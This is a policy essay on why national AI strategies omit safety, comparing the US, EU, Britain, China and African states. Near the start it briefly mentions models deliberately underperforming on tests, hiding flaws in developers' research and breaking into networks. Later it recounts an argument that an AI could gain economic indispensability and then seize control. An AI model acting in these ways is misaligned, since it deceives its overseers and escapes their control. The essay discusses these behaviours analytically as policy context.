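The last case explains why Britain could include loss of control in its security work while the American statement left it out. The incidents of 2026 probably made this risk easier to include, because a model that breaks into a company's network looks much like a hacker. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, or hides a flaw in its developer's research, does not attack anyone's network. Officials who think only about security may therefore recognise a loss of control only after the model has begun to do visible damage.

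Treating catastrophe-focused safety as a security matter has practical advantages. Intelligence agencies have secret weapons data that no university could use in a test, and politicians who distrust "safety" will often pay for defence. But Khlaaf and Myers West warn that separating safety from security is dangerous even for an army. Commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. Faults and attacks also make each other worse, and an attack on a faulty model could lead it to identify the wrong targets.

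They also blame vague talk about "alignment" for making safety easy to dismiss. They correctly point out that Vance, in the speech where he mocked hand-wringing about safety, called for reliable power plants, which depend on the kind of safety engineering that Starr helped create. Their wider charge is that people who warn of existential risk are helping speed up military AI. This is true of some companies, but not of the many researchers who want development to slow down.

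### Measures that serve both meanings

A government does not have to settle the dispute before acting, because some safety provisions help with both kinds of harm.

| Measure | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect on bias and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can find dangerous abilities | Can find unequal error rates |
| Incident reports | Can warn of escapes and misuse | Can reveal patterns of wrongful decisions |
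| Tests in many languages | Close a route around safeguards | Protect people who don't speak English |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes it harder to build a pathogen | None |
| Protection of model weights | Makes theft harder | None |
| Comparing error rates between groups | Little or none | Shows who is treated unfairly |
| A right to appeal automated decisions | Little or none | Lets people correct mistakes |

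Multilingual testing is a good example of a shared measure, and other countries besides India have reason to do it. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise to test whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

Whether a safety measure covers both catastrophe and bias depends on its details. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 limits critical incidents to matters such as catastrophic harm, loss of control and stolen weights, so a developer would not have to report that its model had turned down loan applicants because of their race. Audits can be limited in the same way, because an auditor who knows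 how to test for help with bioweapons may know nothing about employment records. A government that wants both checks has to pay for both kinds of expert.

A single test before release is not enough either. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a frontier model could pass every test at a national institute and still lead to unfair decisions in a welfare office, because the fault may lie in the office's records or in how its staff use the answers. The office therefore has to run its own check on its cases.

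## Why do national agendas leave safety out?

Governments rarely explain why an AI agenda omits safety, and no single reason fits every country. Party politics explains much of the omission in the United States. The European Union leaves safety out largely because a separate law covers it. Poorer countries have little influence over frontier AI, which partly explains why they seldom write about losing control of it.

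The table lists eight possible explanations and what each one predicts. Several may be true of the same country.

| Explanation | Why safety drops out | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Leaders think caution helps a competitor | Safety fades as competition gets tougher, whichever party governs |
| Catch-up | Poorer states put development first | Richer states write more about safety than poorer ones |
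| Position | States that only buy frontier AI leave its dangers to the states that build it | Buyers cover fraud and bias but not loss of control |
| Division of labour | Another law or agency deals with safety | That law or agency exists and covers the missing danger |
| Industry influence | Companies persuade governments to avoid costly rules | Safety weakens once a country has a developer to protect or a supplier advising it |
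| Disbelief | Officials think catastrophe is speculative | Policy changes after real incidents |
| Politics of the word | "Safety" sounds like regulation or like one party's views | The word disappears but some of the measures stay |
| Lack of expertise and consultation | Few people who know or worry about the risks take part | Wider consultation brings more safety provisions |

### Accounts from people who draft strategies

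Most of these explanations are based on motives inferred from documents. The documents' writers would be a better source, but few have spoken publicly. Dean Ball, the lead drafter of America's AI Action Plan, gave a long account in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview from shortly after he left the White House in August 2025.

Ball recalls that Trump's only objective for the plan was to "achieve American AI dominance". Ball had done most of his research before he joined the government, and by late April his draft was about three-quarters the same as the published version. He then sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. When agencies disagreed about wording, he decided, because he was writing the draft. One adviser's opinions on safety can therefore greatly affect what a national plan says about it.

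Some omissions have more mundane causes. Ball wanted a section on farming but dropped it because he didn't have enough proposals he was confident about. A researcher with only the finished text might have concluded that the administration did not care about farmers. Ball is not a neutral witness, because he is describing his own work and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, has since taken a job at OpenAI.

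In Europe, Bucher and colleagues interviewed three policy experts who had helped write national strategies. One said the goals were deliberately "very generic", because the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action" and leave detailed rules for later. The same adviser complained of unbearable media "hysteria" about AI. Officials who want to calm the public have a reason to leave out frightening scenarios, whatever they think of them. Another adviser recalled that in one country the president "imposed the rhetoric". But three interviews is a very small sample, and the study covers strategies from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT.

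Statistical evidence is even thinner. The nearest study, *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), examines whether countries with more digitised public services have fewer publicly known AI failures. Its theory is that smooth administration can hide failures from politicians. That might explain why some officials see no problem to write about, but the study measures reported incidents, not what strategies contain. A direct test would be difficult because there are only about 75 published strategies and several of the eight explanations tend to apply to the same countries.

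### Rivalry and party politics in the United States

American officials often say that caution would help China, and similar thinking is common elsewhere. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) found that American, Chinese and EU policies all present the state as a provider of security in a competitive world. Kraus suggests that other democracies fear precautions would leave them even further behind, citing an estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent. In 2025 NATO published a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months, and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" in order to move fast.

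The change of president in January 2025 is a useful test of whether rivalry with China keeps safety rules out, because the rivalry continued while the party in power changed. Joe Biden also treated China as a competitor and tightened controls on chip exports, but he issued an order requiring developers to report their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day. DeepSeek's R1 model, which alarmed Washington, can't have been the reason, because it came out the same day and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. Rivalry is therefore compatible with safety rules, and the change of party better explains the timing of the repeal. The White House set up reviews of new models in the summer of 2026, when the rivalry still had not eased.

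Part of the difference between the parties is about the word "safety". In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. The Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to AI risk. Yet it also proposed testing AI for weapons risks and researching how to control AI systems. This roughly fits the explanation, since the plan dropped the fairness measures but kept some of the catastrophe-focused ones under other names.

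Ball even thinks Republicans are easier to interest in catastrophic risk. He says Democrats must first show why a danger such as an engineered pathogen matters to teachers' unions and other groups in their coalition, whereas Republicans respond to large aims such as keeping humans in control. He worked for a Republican president, so he may be favoring his own side, and a Democratic president required the safety reports. He is more persuasive when he observes, in the podcast *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), that some people on the right still hear "AI" and think mainly of the algorithms that choose posts on social media. To them, "AI safety" could easily sound like a plan to police speech.

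### Development first in poorer countries

In the catch-up argument, safety is a luxury good, something people spend more on as they get richer. A government short of doctors, teachers and electricity has good reason to use its few experts on problems that are certain and immediate. Many African governments see AI mainly as a way to solve those problems. Nigeria links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* reports that governments there increasingly regard AI as a tool for development and public services, and that they face constraints richer countries do not.

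Iluobe and Selvan, whose study rated the safety content of African strategies, accept part of this argument but make two objections:

1. **The risks are not distant.** During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. A country can't put off protection until it is rich if the harm has already begun. Dependence on foreign technology also builds up from the start and is hard to undo.
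2. **The trade-off between safety and growth is partly a political choice.** Optimistic talk about AI makes caution look like an obstacle, and large technology companies help to decide which subjects governments treat as important.

The first objection is strong for fraud, disinformation and bias, but it barely applies to loss of control, which has not yet harmed any African country. The second depends on how much influence companies have.

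In the African study, richer countries did not consistently score higher on safety, which counts against the idea that safety is a luxury good. Rwanda and Ethiopia, two of the poorest countries in the study, rated medium-high, while Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, with more than twice their income per person, rated low. The catch-up argument is a good explanation for the heavy emphasis that all the strategies put on development, but it does not explain why their safety ratings vary so much.

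Morocco and Egypt are both North African countries with broadly similar incomes and no frontier developer, but Morocco's AI strategy was cautious in tone and rated high on safety, while Egypt's was enthusiastic and rated low. A weak state does not explain Egypt's low rating. In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored 20 countries on how far they had moved from strategy to delivery, including budgets, laws and monitoring, and Egypt and Ethiopia ranked highest.

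One possible reason is that Egypt's AI council published its principles separately, in a 2023 Charter for Responsible AI, which a rating of the strategy would not cover. Another is that Morocco's leaders worry more about safety, since the country also rated high on safety in its speeches. The two countries show that income does not determine how much attention a national strategy gives to safety.

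### Countries that buy frontier AI

A country that builds no frontier models may regard their dangers as a problem for the United States and China. Iluobe and Selvan report that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A minister in Senegal has no frontier developer to regulate, and so may see no point in writing about one in a national AI agenda.

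This explanation fits the African strategies, which focus on harms from current systems, better than the catch-up argument does. Iluobe and Selvan add a practical reason for that focus. Familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit into existing laws, whereas even a government worried about very capable AI may not know what measure to adopt.

Singapore is an exception, since it works on catastrophic risks despite having no frontier developer. It is also rich and has its own AI researchers, so having no developer probably matters most in countries that also lack experts.

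Leaving frontier risks to others is poor policy even where it is understandable. A pathogen designed with an American model would not stay in America. Safety tests done abroad may also miss local problems, because tests designed for rich countries do not transfer reliably to places with different languages and infrastructure. A buyer can at least ask a supplier for its test results, or refuse to use a model in a hospital until someone has tested it in the local language.

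### Safety in another law or agency

Division of labour is the easiest explanation to check, because anyone can look up whether another law covers the dangers an agenda omits. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the catastrophic risks from frontier models that the Commission's growth plan leaves out.

The explanation that governments handle safety outside their AI agendas only partly fits Britain and China, because Britain's testing institute has no legal power over developers and China's binding rules deal mainly with content. It doesn't fit the United States in 2025, because nothing replaced the reporting rules that Trump revoked.

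### Lobbying and the influence of industry

France changed its position on AI rules while Emmanuel Macron was president. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and called for self-regulation instead. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much.

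Kraus thinks Mistral helps explain the reversal, and the timing supports his view. But Macron had wanted French technology companies to succeed since 2017, so he may not have needed much persuading. ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime and made AI matter more to every government. The lobbying was only partly successful, because the final Act does regulate general-purpose models.

Influence can also come through advice. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) reports that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, gave $130 million to the Tony Blair Institute between 2021 and 2023 and has since pledged another $218 million. The institute, run by the former British prime minister, works in at least 45 countries. The journalists interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously. More than a dozen had advised or drawn up recommendations for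 governments in nine countries of the Global South. The work they described ranged from promoting Oracle's services to recommending technology that did not suit local conditions. Agência Pública reported that one former adviser said the institute's role was to "sell them Larry Ellison's gear".

Marvin Akuagwuagwu, who worked on vaccine delivery for the institute's African unit, said senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about power cuts and cyberattacks. "You have to downplay those negative things," he said. The New Statesman points out that Blair may sincerely believe in AI's benefits but that Oracle has a large commercial interest in decisions about public data.

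This is good evidence that a supplier's money can affect the advice governments receive, but weaker evidence that it affects what governments then write. The institute has worked in Rwanda for more than 15 years, yet Rwanda's strategy still rated medium-high on safety. Rwanda also issued a tender in 2021 to replace Oracle's database systems because they cost too much.

Companies may not need to lobby if they already take part in advising the government. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports from committees that advise American states on AI and found that industry appeared to play the most central role in most of them, ahead of government and universities. Many of the recommendations were vague. Alaska's committee, for instance, proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without explaining what misuse meant. The committees also stressed the need to act quickly, which left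 less time to consult others.

### Doubts about catastrophe

Officials seldom say that they consider catastrophic risk far-fetched, so disbelief is hard to document. Ball explained his doubts in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", but thought it unlikely that a model would turn against humanity. He argued that an AI that wanted power would do better to create economic value than to start a fight, since the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses.

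His argument has a gap, because an AI could make itself economically indispensable first and take control later. Still, his example shows that a skeptic need not dismiss every risk. He took terrorist misuse of AI seriously, and the plan he drafted recommended research on controlling AI systems, even though he doubted the main scenario in which people would need it.

The events of 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, the White House turned to testing, but only for hacking. Its task force took up "model control" only after models had broken into outside systems. Officials seem to have taken up each danger once they had seen an example of it. Curi also reports growing public anxiety about AI safety, which could have pushed officials in the same direction.

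Disbelief is a weaker explanation for Britain's agenda. The government wrote about the long-term risk from AGI in 2021, before any incidents of this kind, but its 2025 plan emphasised growth even though the evidence was stronger by then.

### Who gets heard

Most governments write their AI strategies without much help from the public. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined 68 countries and the European Union and found that 43 of the 69 governments had an AI strategy as of October 2022. Of those 43, only 18 had tried to involve citizens in writing it, and 13 had invited anyone to comment. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay showed how comments had changed the text.

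Few people replied to most of the invitations, and those who did usually already knew a lot about AI. Aaronson and Zable also cite research on four Latin American countries that found officials asked for opinions late and mostly online, so people without internet access had little chance to take part.

Wider consultation might favour safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which people chose between different kinds of AI regulation. Those who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. But choosing between hypothetical rules in a survey is easier than commenting on a long government document.

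The American government received more than 10,000 public comments on its plan but kept its objective of dominance. Ball found many of the comments very helpful, especially a few with specific proposals on subjects such as power for data centres. Nigeria is a more encouraging case because more than 120 people helped draft its strategy, which rated high on safety, though most of these people were experts. Aaronson and Zable did not measure how much of each strategy was about safety, so nobody knows whether the governments that listened wrote more about it.

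### When leaving safety out is reasonable

Leaving safety out of a national agenda is sometimes reasonable. A growth plan doesn't need to repeat safety rules that are already law, and a small ministry may do more good by checking welfare software than by writing a superintelligence plan that nobody will carry out.

There is also a case for delaying regulation in countries that build frontier AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning early rules put a country on a course that is hard to change. Kraus gives the example of a law that requires one round of tests before release. Such a law would rest on the assumption that a model stops learning when it goes on sale, which may not be true of future models.

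Ball had also argued, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that special interests could capture a central AI regulator. He meant AI companies and also groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, hospitals, schools and the media. They might use safety rules to keep out a competitor that would serve the public better.

A government can hold off on detailed rules and still train experts, test models and collect incident reports. These steps are easy to reverse, and the government will need what it learns from them to write better rules. Ball accepts some of this. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he favours "robust" measures that people are unlikely to regret, many of which would reduce both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Kraus adds that agreements between countries can take years to negotiate, so governments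 that wait for a crisis before starting talks may not finish in time.

### The danger of treating AI as a security threat

Governments that avoid the word "safety" often address the subject as a matter of national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this can damage policy. Leaders securitize an issue when they persuade people that it threatens their survival and so justifies exceptional measures. They can take a threat-based approach, identifying an enemy and calling for urgent action, or a risk-based approach, trying to reduce a danger through precautions and regulation.

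Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 20.3 percent of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6 percent concerned militarisation. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 3.3 percent concerned regulation and 10.7 percent concerned militarisation. The report also mentioned China 696 times. Some of the difference comes from the commission's job, since a body focused on national security was likely to write more about the military.

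Critics of the threat-based approach expect it to cause harm. Leaders can use an emergency to justify secrecy, surveillance and decisions that bypass the normal process. Governments fund military aims at the expense of other needs. Rivals race harder, find it more difficult to reach agreements, and may attack each other's data centres.

Security measures can still help everyone. If the United States makes its companies protect their models from Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. Countries also gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty banning them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends on which danger a government has in mind. A government has reasons to cooperate with its rivals if it fears pathogens or loss of control, which endanger them too, but not if it mainly fears losing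 to a rival.

They would prefer to manage AI through ordinary regulation, as with medicines and aircraft, where companies routinely have to report test results. That is a sensible aim, but it may be hard to achieve in a country where one party distrusts the word "safety" and both fear China.

### Which explanations fit which countries

| Kind of country | Explanations with the most support | What they leave unexplained |
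|---|---|---|
| United States | Party politics for the cuts of 2025; doubts about catastrophe for what officials ignored until 2026 | How much safety a less competitive government would have kept |
| European Union | Division of labour | Why it delayed its rules on hiring, credit and benefits |
| Britain and China | Division of labour, in part | Why neither has given its work on catastrophic risk legal force |
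| Countries with a young developer, such as France | Protection of a national company | Whether lobbying changed the government's mind or only suited it |
| Countries that buy frontier AI | Position, for silence about loss of control; catch-up, for the emphasis on growth | Why similar countries, such as Morocco and Egypt, differ |

Rivalry adds pressure to leave safety out in most of these countries, but it can't alone explain the omission, because governments that feared the same competitors have made different choices about safety. Lack of consultation is common enough to matter, though the evidence for its effect is weaker than for any other cause.

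Anyone can check the division of labour in the law, but the other judgements here depend mostly on timing and on comparisons between texts. The American case is stronger because one drafter has described his work in detail. No comparable account exists for Morocco or Egypt, and interviews with the people who wrote those strategies would probably reveal more than rereading them.
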